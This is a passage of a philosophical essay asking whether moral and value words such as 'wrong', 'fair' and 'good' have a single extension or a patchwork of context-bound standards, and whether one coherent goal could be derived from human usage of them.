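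Differences between individuals could be just dialects, like Anna's and Ben's, or differences of opinion about morality among people who mean the same thing. Variation within one person is better evidence for patches. If a woman infers from "robbery is wrong" that anyone who denies it is mistaken, but doesn't infer this from "abortion is wrong", then the word supports different inferences in different domains. This is the pattern of a Stokes facade, in which the reasoning changes at a border but the word may refer to the same property throughout. These experiments don't show that "wrong" refers to one property when people talk about robbery and another when they talk about abortion.

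The effect of agreement makes even a Stokes facade doubtful. An engineer does not start treating rubber as brittle because she hears that her colleagues agree about it. If being told what others think can move a claim from the relative group to the objective one, the border does not depend on the kind of act in question. Perhaps people take wide agreement as a sign that there is a fact to agree about, which would be reasonable. But then they are using one method for all the cases and getting different results.

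### Is there anything that makes a judgment moral?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the neuroscientist Thalia Wheatley argue that moral judgments have no unifying feature. Such a feature would have to be common to moral judgments, set them apart from other judgments, and let researchers generalise from a few of them to the rest. In papers from 2012 and 2014, they consider the main candidates (the judgments' content, how it feels to make them, their force, their form, their function, and the brain mechanisms behind them) and find none that meets all three conditions. Many people, for instance, think it wrong to break a promise to a dead friend, whom the breach can no longer hurt, so harm does not seem to be the common content. Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley recommend that scientists study narrower kinds of moral judgment separately.

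People make moral judgments about a wide range of things. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, analysed 369,161 dilemmas and 11 million comments from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The topics ranged from broken promises to feelings people had kept to themselves, and the most common were about what people owe to those they have a relationship with. This variety does not show that "wrong" has several meanings. "Illegal" covers murder, tax fraud and bad parking, but in each case it means that the law forbids the act.

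Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley's argument is stronger than an appeal to variety, because they also consider features that do not depend on subject matter. But they argue by elimination, so they could have missed a feature. Their argument is also about the whole class of moral judgments, which includes judgments that an act is cruel, unfair or disloyal. That class could lack a common feature even if each of these words stood for a single property, just as the things in a kitchen drawer may have little in common although "fork" and "corkscrew" each have a clear meaning. Their conclusion is a problem for a general science of morality, but it does not establish whether "wrong" is a patchwork.

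Shiller, in *The Unity of Moral Attitudes*, proposes that moral thought has a common core. He holds that moral concepts have the function of influencing action, which they perform in simple judgments such as "insurance fraud is wrong". A moral concept may have no function when people wonder whether fraud is wrong, or suppose for the sake of argument that it isn't, but it is still the same concept because of what it does in the simple judgments. Shiller compares this to a daydream about a horse, which is about a horse because of what the concept of a horse does when people see horses or form beliefs about them.

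If this is right, very different uses of "wrong" can belong to one concept. But uses that share a function need not have the same extension. Fire alarms and burglar alarms are both meant to make people act, but they respond to different things. Similarly, "wrong" might influence action in every setting but apply to acts that cause suffering in one and to broken agreements in another.

### Words that describe and evaluate

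Philosophers call words such as "good" and "wrong" thin, because they evaluate a thing without describing it much. They call "cruel", "selfish" and "generous" thick, because these words both evaluate and describe. Someone who calls an act cruel is usually criticising it, and is also implying something like enjoyment of another's suffering. Thick words might seem the most stable part of the moral vocabulary, because their descriptive content limits what they can apply to.

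Their evaluative force nevertheless seems to change with context. Someone worried about new safety rules in American football might plead, "Don't change this beautiful and brutal game." R. M. Hare, who thought that moral words mainly prescribe actions, noted that "tidy" and "industrious" are normally praise, yet we can criticise someone for being too tidy or too industrious. Simon Blackburn imagined people complaining that this year's carnival was not lewd enough. Some philosophers conclude that evaluation is not part of what such words mean, and that speakers merely use the words to convey it.

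Väyrynen (2011), in *Thick Concepts and Variability*, argues that the examples do not support this conclusion. "Too" and "not enough" compare a thing with a standard. If Michael is too industrious to visit the wineries of Bordeaux, he exceeds the amount of work that would leave time for the trip. The criticism comes from exceeding that limit, so "industrious" can remain a word of praise, just as warmth can be good in a bath that is too warm. Other apparent changes between praise and criticism come from what the speaker hints at. A viewer who admires a deceitful contestant on a reality show may mean only that deceit is a good way to win.

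Väyrynen allows that other examples may involve a genuine change from criticism to praise. He argues that these would not settle the matter either, because several accounts of what thick words mean can explain them, including some in which evaluation is part of the meaning.

Whether a moral word has patches depends less on where its evaluation comes from than on whether its extension changes with that evaluation. A fan and a neurologist may both call football brutal, one with pleasure and the other with alarm, and agree about which tackles are brutal. The inference from "brutal" to "bad" then holds only for the neurologist, but the word's extension is the same for both. Some philosophers, including John McDowell, think that nobody could tell which new acts to call cruel without sharing the outlook of those who use the word. If they are right, a change in evaluation could change the extension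 too. Showing this would require cases in which the fan and the neurologist classified tackles differently even after watching the same replays.

### Talking past each other

The main objection to all these views is that people who mean different things by a moral word cannot use it to disagree. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. In van Gorkum's version, the islanders say that killing outsiders for their scalps is good, and the missionary says it is very bad. They obviously disagree. But if the islanders mean that their customs approve of the killing, and the missionary means that it breaks an objective moral law, then both could be right. Hare concluded that they must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell (2013) point out that philosophers often infer a shared meaning from a genuine disagreement in this way.

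This objection is a bigger problem for Gill's view than for ordinary relativism. A relativist can say that "good" always means "in line with the standards of the speaker's community", so that two members of one community can contradict each other. If Gill is right, even members of the same community may be using different concepts.

Van Gorkum replies that people can disagree about something they convey without literally saying it. If Cody says that John ate some of the cookies and Sally answers, "No, John ate all of the cookies," both statements can be true, since anyone who ate all of them also ate some. Sally is rejecting Cody's suggestion that there are some left. If John wants a beach holiday and Mary prefers the mountains, neither has said anything false, but they can't both get what they want if they go on holiday together. Following the philosopher Stephen Finlay, van Gorkum thinks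 many moral disputes are like the one about the holiday. The missionary and the islanders each reveal an attitude to the killing, and the attitudes conflict.

Other disputes are about beliefs. Suppose an objectivist says eating meat is morally fine and a relativist says it is wrong. Both would condemn causing great suffering for no good reason, so they may actually be arguing about whether eating meat does that.

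The engineers who ranked the tile and the rubber differently did not contradict each other either, but they would still disagree if they had to choose one for a floor.

Van Gorkum also cites an experiment by Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe, in which participants judged speakers from very different cultures who made opposite claims about stabbing a random passer-by. Many participants said the speakers disagreed but that neither had to be incorrect. So at least some people recognise moral disagreements in which both sides may be right.

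Van Gorkum's reply shows that genuine disagreement does not prove a shared meaning, but it is less convincing as an account of how moral arguments usually go. Mary can answer "No, I prefer the mountains," but she can't tell John that what he said is false, because he does want to go to the beach. People in moral arguments often say "That's false." Van Gorkum would have to treat this as a mistake or as loose talk. Khoo and Knobe's result supports him only in cases where people are willing to say that nobody is incorrect.

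Conflicting attitudes also don't explain how people use one another's moral claims when they agree. Suppose Ben tells Anna that lying is wrong. She already believes that if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong, so she concludes that getting him to lie is wrong. If Ben meant only that his community forbids lying, and her conditional is about a universal moral law, her argument is invalid. In a footnote, Van Gorkum mentions a related problem about inferences between judgments that one speaker makes in different contexts. He expects his solution to help with it but does not work out how. In Wilson's terms, Anna does not know that she needs a translation principle for using Ben's claims in her own reasoning.

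Van Gorkum acknowledges another difficulty, which is to explain why people would have several moral concepts at all if moral disputes are mainly conflicts of attitude. He suggests that different concepts serve different purposes. Calling something objectively wrong may help to rally people against those who do it, while a relative claim may encourage tolerance. He admits that this is speculative.

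Sinnott-Armstrong separately objects that moral words fail the standard tests for ambiguity. One test is to use both senses of a word in a single sentence. "The bank was muddy and refused me a loan" sounds like a joke, but "Torture and premarital sex are both wrong" doesn't, even when the speaker thinks that only the wrongness of torture is a matter of fact. This is good evidence that "wrong" is not ambiguous in the way "bank" is. But "This steel and this rubber are both hard" doesn't sound like a joke either, so a word can fail the test and still be a patchwork.

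The objection from disagreement is much stronger against dialects than against patches. If Anna and Ben share the same patches and are discussing the same kind of case, they are using the same method, so when one says "wrong" and the other says "not wrong", they contradict each other. The objection applies to patches only where they overlap. Suppose a nurse has learned to judge what doctors do mainly by how much patients suffer, and a lawyer mainly by what patients agreed to. A surgeon performs a painful and useless operation on a man who understood this and insisted on having it. The nurse says the surgeon acted wrongly, and the lawyer says he didn't. If each accepts the other's method elsewhere, and they still differ after going through all the facts and their reasons, their disagreement would look like the path-dependence of "hard". The experiments on objectivity could not have detected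 this, because their questions were about what follows from a moral disagreement, not how people had decided that an act was wrong.

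## What could hold a value concept together

Nobody has yet tested whether people like the nurse and the lawyer would go on disagreeing after comparing all the facts and their reasons. Until somebody does, the case for patches in value words depends mostly on an analogy with physical words. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Speakers apply "hard" by different methods to different materials. Each method works in its own domain, and no single property determines the word's extension in all of them.
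2. "Hard" became like this because people extended it to new materials, solving one practical problem at a time.
3. People extended words such as "happy", "fair" and "wrong" in the same way, and now apply them by different standards in different settings.
4. Each standard works in its own setting, and something besides the speakers' agreement explains why it works there and fails elsewhere.
5. Words that resemble each other in these ways usually have the same structure.
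6. So there is probably no single property that determines the extension of "happy", "fair" or "wrong".

The first two premises have good support. The third is plausible, though the evidence about "wrong" is thin. The fifth has exceptions even in engineering. The Brinell and Vickers tests turned out to measure largely the same property, but engineers could find this out by studying metals. The fourth premise is the weakest, because it is hard to say what would make it true.

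The Brinell test suits steel but not rubber, which springs back. An engineer who ignores this will find out when a part fails. She decides what the part is for, but the material then determines whether her method was any good. Now suppose the lawyer judges the surgeon only by what the patient agreed to. If the patient bitterly regretted the operation, the nurse would count that as a sign that the lawyer had taken his standard too far. The lawyer could answer that people are entitled to make choices they will regret. The nurse and the lawyer agree about what happened, but not about whether it counts as a failure.

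Happiness seems to be an easier case, but a doctor could know where a mood questionnaire predicts recovery from an illness without knowing where it measures happiness. The questionnaire might, for example, predict how quickly adults will recover but not how quickly children will, and facts about adults and children would explain the difference.

### Wiggins and Williams on what ethics lacks

In a 1978 essay, David Wiggins and Bernard Williams argued that ethics has no deeper level for a theory to discover. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, quotes their remark that "this is not a subject after all where very much is hidden". They allow that people's motives or the real meaning of their words may be hidden, but they deny that ethics has anything like the microscopic structure that chemists and physicists study.

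Wiggins and Williams criticize philosophers who look for the simplest theory that fits our moral judgments. A physicist who plots the pressure of a gas against its volume can draw many curves through her points. She has reason to prefer some of them because the gas also behaves in a definite way between the points, and she can measure it there. A philosopher with a list of judgments about promises can also find several principles that fit them. According to Wiggins and Williams, it makes almost no sense to ask which principle is closest to an independent reality, unless that reality is people's moral consciousness. People can consult that whenever they like, and they may be able to improve it, but not by claiming to have found its secret laws.

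This is more of a challenge than a proof, because a philosopher who thinks ethics has a deeper level can try to describe it. It also doesn't follow that value words lack a single extension. "Checkmate" has one, and nothing about checkmate is hidden. But people designed the rules of chess to fit together, whereas nobody designed the use of "wrong". If Wiggins and Williams are right, we lose the physicist's reason for expecting unity at a deeper level, and one way of finding it. Tabor could show that two hardness tests measured the same thing by working out what happens to metal under an indenter, but there would be nothing comparable to work out about the nurse's standard and the lawyer's.

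### Are truths about values systematic?

Queloz uses the passage to argue that truths about values are at least partly asystematic, which is why he doubts that language models can fill gaps in their knowledge of values by inference. A body of truths is systematic if the truths are consistent and support one another, so that someone who has lost one can often recover it from the rest. In an example he borrows from Nicholas Rescher, a three-by-three grid contains a single x. If you know that the x isn't in the top row, the bottom row, or the right-hand square of the middle row, you can infer that it isn't in the right-hand column.

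Unlike geography, ethics often doesn't work this way, because someone who knew exactly which lies were kind and which were dishonest still couldn't infer from that which lies to tell.

Queloz sometimes makes the stronger claim that truths about values are inconsistent, but his examples don't show this. "In view of honesty, she ought to tell him" and "in view of kindness, she ought not to tell him" can both be true, just as a tile can be harder than rubber by one test and softer by another. The two statements contradict each other only if we leave out the qualifications.

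Science may not be fully systematic either. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright describes it as a patchwork of models that suit particular domains, rather than a pyramid with physics at the top. She pictures the sciences as separate balloons, all tied to the same material world. Queloz points out that we can state many systematic truths about that world in plain language, such as that there are two trees under the balloons. He sees no direct counterpart in ethics, where the values themselves conflict, as well as the theories of them.

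The contrast is sound, except that the nurse and the lawyer do share a material world, with one operation, one patient and one signed form. In Cartwright's picture, the world gives the sciences a common subject and also determines where each model fails. The operation gives the nurse and the lawyer a common subject too, but nothing about it seems to determine which of their standards applies.

### Conflicts of values and patchworks of standards

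Queloz's argument relies on value pluralism, which Isaiah Berlin and Williams defended. Pluralists hold that there are many distinct values, that some of them cannot be fully realized together even in the best circumstances, and that no common unit or fixed order of priority settles every choice between them. Berlin's best-known example is the conflict between liberty and equality: "total liberty for the wolves is death to the lambs".

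The claim that values conflict is different from the claim that value words are patchworks, though the two are easy to confuse. When values conflict, two considerations oppose each other, and both may be perfectly clear. Suppose a man asks his friend whether his terrible novel is any good. Everyone can agree that praising it would be kind but dishonest. The friend's difficulty is deciding what to do, and a better understanding of "kind" or "honest" wouldn't help her.

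In a patchwork, different standards govern one word. People call a race fair if the same rules apply to every runner, even though the fastest takes the whole prize. They call a family meal fairly shared if everybody gets enough, even though the cook did all the work. These standards can coexist for years without forcing a hard choice, because people don't judge meals by the standard they use for races.

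Some cases involve both conflicting standards for applying a word and conflicting values. Suppose a farmer dies and leaves his children to divide the farm fairly. His daughter has worked on it without pay for twenty years, and his son is disabled and has no income. By the standard of contribution, most of the farm should go to her, but by the standard of need, most of it should go to him. The two standards for "fair" therefore support opposite answers. The values also conflict, because rewarding work and relieving hardship both matter and the farm is too small for both.

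One way to separate the two problems is to stop using the word "fair". If the only trouble is that the word has two standards, the disagreement should end when each person says which standard they mean, as the engineers' dispute about the tile and the rubber does. But the daughter and the son can say "what I earned" and "what I need" instead, and they will still disagree about how to divide the farm. People can face a painful conflict even when their words have single, clear meanings, so evidence for pluralism is not evidence for patchworks.

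Queloz, in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, similarly distinguishes tensions within a concept from tensions between concepts. For the first kind, he gives a simplified legal example from the logician Graham Priest. One rule lets property-holders vote, and another bars women from voting. Officials can follow both rules for generations, but the rules conflict once a woman acquires property.

Pluralists often support their view by pointing to regret, but regret need not involve more than one value. If you discover that two of your beliefs about geography conflict, you give one up. If you break a promise to a friend in order to help a stranger, however, you may rightly go on thinking that the promise mattered, and apologize. This shows that something of value was lost, but not that there were two values. A lifeboat crew that can reach either five people or one, for example, will regret the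 death of the one, although the only value involved may be saving lives.

Some apparent conflicts may instead come from the vagueness of "better". Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, compares two artists with two balding men. Alfred has 1,000 hairs spread over his head, and Bert has 1,500 clustered just above his ears. It is unclear who is balder, and they aren't equally bald either, since one extra hair wouldn't settle the matter. Which artist is better may be unclear in the same way. This example shows that a word can combine several scales without having patches. "Balder" depends on more than one scale, as "harder" does, but we can count the hairs on any head and see how they are spread, whereas different hardness tests suit different materials.

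### Boyd's cluster of human goods

The American philosopher Richard Boyd proposed something that could hold the concept "good" together, as the material world does for "hard". Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, describes the proposal as the classic manifesto of Cornell realism, the view that moral properties are natural and that we can learn about them much as scientists learn about the world.

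Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, starts with things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation, control over one's life, and the enjoyment of learning and art. In moderation, these goods support one another. Friends find it easier to cooperate, for example, and people who cooperate often become friends. Education, democracy and customs of mutual respect help keep the goods together. Boyd identifies moral goodness with this self-sustaining cluster, and thinks "good" refers to it because the cluster has influenced how people use the word. Some biological species are similar clusters. No single feature makes an animal a tiger, but the features of tigers occur together because tigers share ancestors and breed with one another.

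If Boyd is right, the fourth premise of the analogy is true and the conclusion is false. Each local standard would work because it detected part of the cluster, and it would fail where that part and the rest no longer occurred together. The standards would be different signs of one thing, as stripes and paw prints are signs of the same animal, so "good" would still have one referent.

Whether human goods form such a cluster is partly an empirical question, and they could form more than one. The goods of family life might support one another through affection and long acquaintance, and the goods of commerce through contracts and competition. "Good" might then refer to one cluster at home and another at work. Dougherty notes that a realist like Boyd can accept something like this by saying that several kinds are equally strong candidates for the word's referent and that it is indeterminate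 which one it refers to.

A single cluster would still leave many comparisons open. Suppose one village has closer friendships and another has more personal freedom. Knowing that friendship and freedom usually support each other isn't enough to decide which village is better. A similar gap in the concept "tiger" causes biologists little trouble, because they rarely need to know which of two animals is more of a tiger, but people who use "good" constantly need to compare options.

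### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a different objection, based on Putnam's planet with XYZ in its rivers. The people of Moral Twin Earth use "right" and "good" as we do, to decide how to act and to criticize one another. On Earth, the properties that regulate these words happen to be those of a theory that judges acts by their results, while on Moral Twin Earth they are those of a theory based on duties. An Earthling says it is right to punish an innocent man if that is the only way to prevent a deadly riot, and a Twin Earthling says it isn't.

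On Boyd's account, their words refer to different properties, so both could be correct. Putnam says the same about "water", where it seems plausible. Travellers who learned the chemistry would realize they had been using one word for two liquids, and would stop arguing. But the two people arguing about the innocent man would surely keep arguing after learning what regulated their words. Horgan and Timmons concluded that the main function of moral words is not to refer to properties.

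Boyd's 1988 essay considered communities that use "good" for different properties. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), which comments on a book by Timothy Williamson, quotes Boyd's remark in that essay that each community would still be studying something independent of its own theories and beliefs. Sharon Street objected in 2006 that no neutral standard would then determine whose sense of "good" was better. Boyd's remark is a reasonable defence of objectivity, but it leaves no single property to hold the word together across the communities.

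We can ask the same question about the patches of a single community. If research showed that "wrong" referred to causing suffering in the nurse's patch and to violating consent in the lawyer's, the two would probably keep arguing about the surgeon, because they would still disagree about how surgeons should act. The engineers would stop arguing about the tile and the rubber once they learned that their word referred to different properties, apart from any choice they had to make between the two materials. That the nurse and the lawyer would keep arguing suggests that something besides a common referent keeps their argument on one subject, though, as van Gorkum's examples showed, it doesn't prove that their words refer to the same property.

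Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, replies to Horgan and Timmons by replacing natural kinds with what he calls moral kinds. We rely on chemistry to tell us what counts as the same liquid, but on moral theory, rather than any science, to tell us what counts as the same sort of wrong. Acts with nothing physical or psychological in common could therefore belong to one moral kind, much as coins and bank balances are both money. People on two planets could mean the same thing by "right" even if different natural properties regulated their use of the word.

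This explains how different standards could track one thing, but it doesn't establish that they do. The best moral theory might recognize several kinds of wrong with no more general kind underlying them, and Sayre-McCord deliberately leaves open what moral kinds are. From his account we know what to look for if "wrong" has a single referent, but we would have to work out the moral theory before we could find it.

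### A shared practical role

People on both planets use "right" to guide action, and perhaps that is enough to make it one concept. On this view, "wrong" is one concept because to call an act wrong is to count it as something not to do, and usually as something to blame others for doing, whichever acts people apply the word to. This fits Moral Twin Earth well and explains why the nurse and the lawyer are arguing about the same question.

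It also explains why learning more about a word's patches may not help anyone decide what to do. Dougherty describes a woman wondering whether to do something that seems borderline wrong. A linguistic anthropologist tells her that closer study shows her community's conventions definitely apply "wrong" to it. It would be strange if this settled whether she should do it. By contrast, a machinist who learns that a specification means hardness on the Rockwell scale knows which test to run.

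But as with the function that Shiller gives to moral concepts, a shared role can make "wrong" one concept without giving it one extension.

Perhaps the need to act can hold a value concept together. People use "wrong" to make decisions, so they need a single verdict where their standards disagree. A surgeon, for example, can't both operate and not operate. "Hard" is different, because an engineer can record two hardness values for one sample. The need for a verdict pushes people to settle overlapping cases, but it doesn't mean that one verdict was already correct. A court has to decide for one side even when the law doesn't settle the case, and a different judge might have decided for the other. If people settle cases one at a time, their verdicts may depend on which cases come first, as the islanders' verdict on the bomber did.

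### Dworkin on values that support one another

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that values could support one another without needing a more basic foundation. He debated this with Williams at a conference in New York in 1998, and Queloz reconstructs the debate in detail.

Dworkin agreed that liberty conflicts with equality if liberty means doing whatever you want without interference. But he said we can't do "a DNA analysis of liberty", so we have to ask which conception of it we have most reason to accept. He proposed that a person's liberty is only the part of her freedom that a government would wrong her by restricting. If a government justly taxes a rich landowner to pay for schools, she has less freedom but just as much liberty, and the conflict with equality disappears. He regarded this as a reason to accept the definition. It would also spare governments from having to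 wrong some citizens whatever they did.

More than one set of definitions can be mutually supporting, though. We could keep liberty as freedom from interference and redefine equality as the same protection from interference for everybody. These definitions also fit together well, but under them the tax does reduce the landowner's liberty. Dworkin could answer that we should choose the set that is most attractive overall, not just the neatest. The choice then depends mostly on judgments about what is attractive, and the landowner and her poorest neighbour may judge differently.

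Dworkin's proposal is also a reform. If everyone adopted it, "liberty" might come to have a single extension, but that wouldn't show that the word has one now or that earlier speakers meant what he proposed.

Williams objected that the landowner will still mind. People want a concept of liberty because they mind when other people force them to do things or stop them from doing what they want. We can't redirect this concern, he said, "simply nominalistically, by redefining a word". He thought the same concern also connected the very different ideas of liberty in history, such as a disciplined life in an independent republic and "freedom on Eighth Avenue". The concern plays a similar role to the reasoning strategy that Novick and Haueis propose for "hardness". It connects the uses of the word and explains how people can argue about them, but it doesn't determine which restrictions count as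 a loss of liberty.

### When untidy concepts are useful

Queloz develops Williams's objection into a general defence of untidy concepts. He argues that vagueness and inconsistency are defects in logic and in sciences that aim at a systematic theory, but that elsewhere we should judge a concept by whether it serves people's concerns, given their abilities and circumstances. A more precise concept can serve those concerns less well, just as a razor blade is sharper than a bread knife but worse for cutting bread. Queloz counts only concerns that people would still endorse after well-informed reflection on them and their origins.

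One of his examples is a US disability programme whose administrators had used a precise definition of disability that excluded some people who plainly deserved help. Congress found that a vaguer definition worked better because it gave some discretion to the officials who met the applicants. Another example, from Herbert Marcuse, is about the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric factory. Workers complained in general terms that conditions were bad. Industrial sociologists translated the complaints into precise statements, such as that a washbowl had been dirty on a particular occasion. Managers could then deal with the washbowl without anyone having to consider whether something was wrong with the factory as a whole.

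Dworkin's definition of liberty might have a similar effect. It removes a conflict between two concepts without removing the conflict between the things people care about. The tax may be justified despite the burden on the landowner, but a government that sees no loss of liberty may not notice that burden.

Wilson defends physicists' patchy descriptions on similar grounds, since they let physicists avoid calculations that nobody could finish. But Queloz's examples are mostly about vague concepts or conflicts between concepts, so they don't directly show that it is useful for one word to have several standards. The obvious way to tidy "fair" would be to split it into two words. The farmer's children could then say exactly what they meant, but they might also find it easier to ignore each other. The son could agree that his sister had earned the land, and she could agree that he needed it,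 without either admitting that this mattered to who should get it. When they argue about what is fair, they at least accept that both considerations bear on the same decision. That is a weak reason to keep the shared word, since people could learn to say the same thing with two words.

Queloz's account is more helpful with the fourth premise of the analogy. Human needs and circumstances could explain why a standard works in one setting and fails in another. Runners want to find out who is fastest, so equal rules and unequal prizes suit a race. A family has to feed people who can't all contribute equally, so need is a better standard for sharing food. If it shared food according to running speed, slower members could go hungry, even if the family called the arrangement fair.

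Needs depend on our words more than steel does, because the concepts people learn also shape what they come to care about. Needs still limit which standards will work, so the fourth premise may be true of at least some value words. But they give less guidance where the standards overlap. The daughter's claim to a reward for twenty years of work and the son's need for an income explain why each standard is relevant to the farm, but they don't settle how to divide it.

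## Deriving a single goal from human usage

The farmer's children need only one way to divide one farm, whereas a single goal would have to rank all outcomes from best to worst, including many that nobody has ever had to choose between. Suppose someone tries to derive such a ranking from how people use value words. The data are judgments people make in particular contexts, such as a doctor's judgment that one treatment is better than another for a dying patient. A ranking fits the data if it places X above Y whenever people judge X to be better than Y.

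Even if "wrong" had a single extension, it would only divide acts into two groups. The ranking also requires an order within each group, so comparative words such as "better" and "fairer" matter most here.

A moral realist may think that one ranking is correct whatever anybody says. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Alexander allows for this and tells such readers to "just do the thing that's actually ethical". But even if the realist is right, we can't find that ranking by fitting it to usage unless usage determines it. Usage might not determine it, either because no ranking fits people's judgments or because several do.

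### Three sound judgments and no ranking

A woman leaves her town enough money for one project, and her trustees consider a hospice, a nursing school with a free clinic, and a library. The hospice and the nursing school would both care for the sick, so the trustees compare them by how much suffering they would relieve, and the hospice does better. The nursing school and the library would both educate people, so the trustees compare them by how much people would learn, and the nursing school does better. The woman had often talked about the library and the hospice and wanted the library more, so the trustees judge the library better than the hospice.

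Each standard suits the pair of options the trustees apply it to. But no ranking can fit all three judgments, because A would have to rank above B, B above C, and C above A, which would put A above itself. Exactly one ranking fits each pair of judgments, so a rule to overrule as few judgments as possible would leave three rankings tied.

The trustees could remove the cycle by considering suffering, learning and the woman's wishes every time, if they had a fixed way of weighing the three, but their judgments so far don't supply one. Counting how many considerations favour each project might still produce a cycle. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) cites a 1954 example in which someone prefers whichever option is better on at least two of three criteria and ends up with cyclic preferences.

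Some evidence suggests that real moral judgments don't form cycles. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* reports a test of 28 people that allowed for some inconsistency from one choice to the next. Each person's choices were compatible with a single ranking, applied unreliably. A stricter model that allowed much less error performed poorly. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, many people facing a dilemma chose a compromise that partly satisfied both values, and their judgments met a demanding standard of consistency that excludes cycles.

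These results are evidence against the view that ordinary moral judgment is chaotic. But both studies examined judgments of one kind, and the trustees' cycle arises only when someone combines judgments from different patches.

People can also rank two acts in the opposite order when the question changes. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 719 participants, which asked about killing one person directly to save many others and killing one person indirectly to save a few. People who judged the acts separately rated the direct killing as worse, but people who saw them side by side rated it as better. This is weak evidence for patches, because neither way of asking is obviously the right one for some class of acts. Perhaps someone who sees one case alone can't tell whether the number saved is large.

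### Two scores and no common unit

Numerical scores contain more information than rankings, so they might seem to solve the problem. Suppose an elderly man is deciding where to live. His doctor scores each option for safety, and his daughter scores it for how freely he could live there:

| Option | Safety | Freedom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing home | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Sheltered flat | 6 | 6 | 6 |
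| His own house | 1 | 9 | 5 |

The flat has the highest average. If the daughter had marked out of 100 instead of 10, her scores would have been 20, 60 and 90, and the house would have won with an average of 45.5, against 33 for the flat and 14.5 for the nursing home. If the doctor had marked out of 100 and the daughter out of 10, the nursing home would have won with 46, against 33 for the flat and 9.5 for the house. Neither change affects the doctor's opinion about safety or the daughter's opinion about freedom.

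We could give both scores the same range by dividing each by the highest score in its column. The flat then wins again, with an average of 0.67 against 0.61 for the nursing home. But suppose the man adds the option of sailing round the world alone, which scores 0 for safety and 30 for freedom. Dividing the freedom scores by 30 gives averages of 0.43 for the flat, 0.53 for the nursing home and 0.50 for sailing, so adding an option that nobody is going to choose makes the nursing home win.

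Usage could supply the missing unit if people made direct trade-offs between the two scores. We could ask the man how much freedom he would give up for one more point of safety. His answers would determine how to combine the scores if they were the same in every context, but not if they depended on whether he was in the doctor's surgery or his own garden.

### Rankings that agree until something new happens

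Several rankings may also fit every judgment that people have made so far. Suppose they have only compared outcomes with the same number of people. Ranking those outcomes by total happiness gives the same order as ranking them by average happiness, because the total is the average multiplied by the number of people. The two rankings can differ when a choice affects how many people there will be. Ten people with 8 units of happiness each have a higher average than a hundred people with 5 units each, but a lower total (80 rather than 500).

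Alexander compares such cases to the railway map of the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it makes no difference which line a passenger takes, but after that the lines run to opposite ends of the region. Similarly, utilitarian, religious and rule-based moralities all condemn stealing from the poor, but they differ on what to do with the whole universe. He thinks this divergence happens within one person too, since most of us have been trying to follow several moralities at once.

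The railway map is a better model here than his earlier model of two correlated measures, because those measures can diverge in ordinary cases as well as extreme ones. The map also resembles the islanders' situation before the bomber arrived, when every rule for using "bird" gave the same result.

### Choosing one standard or averaging them all

The simplest way to get a single ranking is to choose one patch and apply its standard everywhere. Queloz quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who says that we have to make our values "clear and consistent" before we put them into machines, and likes utilitarianism because it offers a unified system for weighing values. If the trustees judged every project by the suffering it relieved, their cycle would disappear and the hospice would come first. If they judged every project by how much people learned, the nursing school would come first, and if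 they considered only the woman's wishes, the library would. Their usage favours none of these choices and counts against all three, because the trustees have so far rejected each standard for two of the three comparisons. Greene could answer that utilitarianism is true, but that would be a moral argument, not a description of usage.

Averaging treats the patches more equally, but it needs the common unit that the doctor and the daughter lacked. Voting doesn't need a unit, but even when every voter is consistent, the majority's preferences can form a cycle and so fail to rank the options. Gustafsson describes three equal groups of voters. One ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the voters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

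### What people would endorse after reflection

Perhaps we should look at the judgments people would make if they knew all the relevant facts and thought carefully about their inconsistencies. This is the most attractive proposal, because people revise their values for good reasons. Someone who learns that fish feel pain may decide that she was wrong to treat them carelessly. The proposal assumes that reflection leads people to the same judgments however they go about it.

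The trustees' case shows how that assumption could fail. Suppose each of three trustees reflects by going through the judgments one at a time, and gives up any judgment that conflicts with those she has already accepted:

| Judgments she considers first | Judgment she gives up | Her final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | C over A | A, B, C |
| B over C, C over A | A over B | B, C, A |
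| C over A, A over B | B over C | C, A, B |

All three trustees know the same facts and make no mistakes in logic, but each ranks a different project first. In practice, a trustee might find a reason to give up the same judgment whatever order she considered them in. For example, she might decide that a dead woman's wishes should only break ties. Then the order wouldn't matter, at least if everyone found the same reason convincing.

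The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that we can count on this. He calls the claim of robust convergence "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", and he thinks the result depends on where a person starts and how she resolves the tensions in her values. He compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. The two groups think in much the same way and even write for the same blogs. Yet with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

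Carlsmith also reports an explanation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written for many years about the dangers of AI. A person's false beliefs get corrected when her predictions fail, but nothing similar corrects values that are merely different. We should expect this if Wiggins and Williams are right that ethics has no hidden level.

This doesn't prove that people would diverge, since Carlsmith's examples are people who already hold a systematic theory, and most people don't. But someone who wants to derive the goal from ideal reflection needs evidence that people would converge, and nobody has observed ideal reflection. "Ideal" is also a value word. One person may think that good reflection requires long discussion with opponents, and another that it requires solitude, and they may have to settle that disagreement before they can start reflecting.

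### Extending concepts when they break down

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong has worked on a more gradual method called concept extrapolation. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he explains that a goal can fail when the concepts that define it stop fitting together in a new situation, which he calls model splintering. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend those concepts sensibly to that situation.

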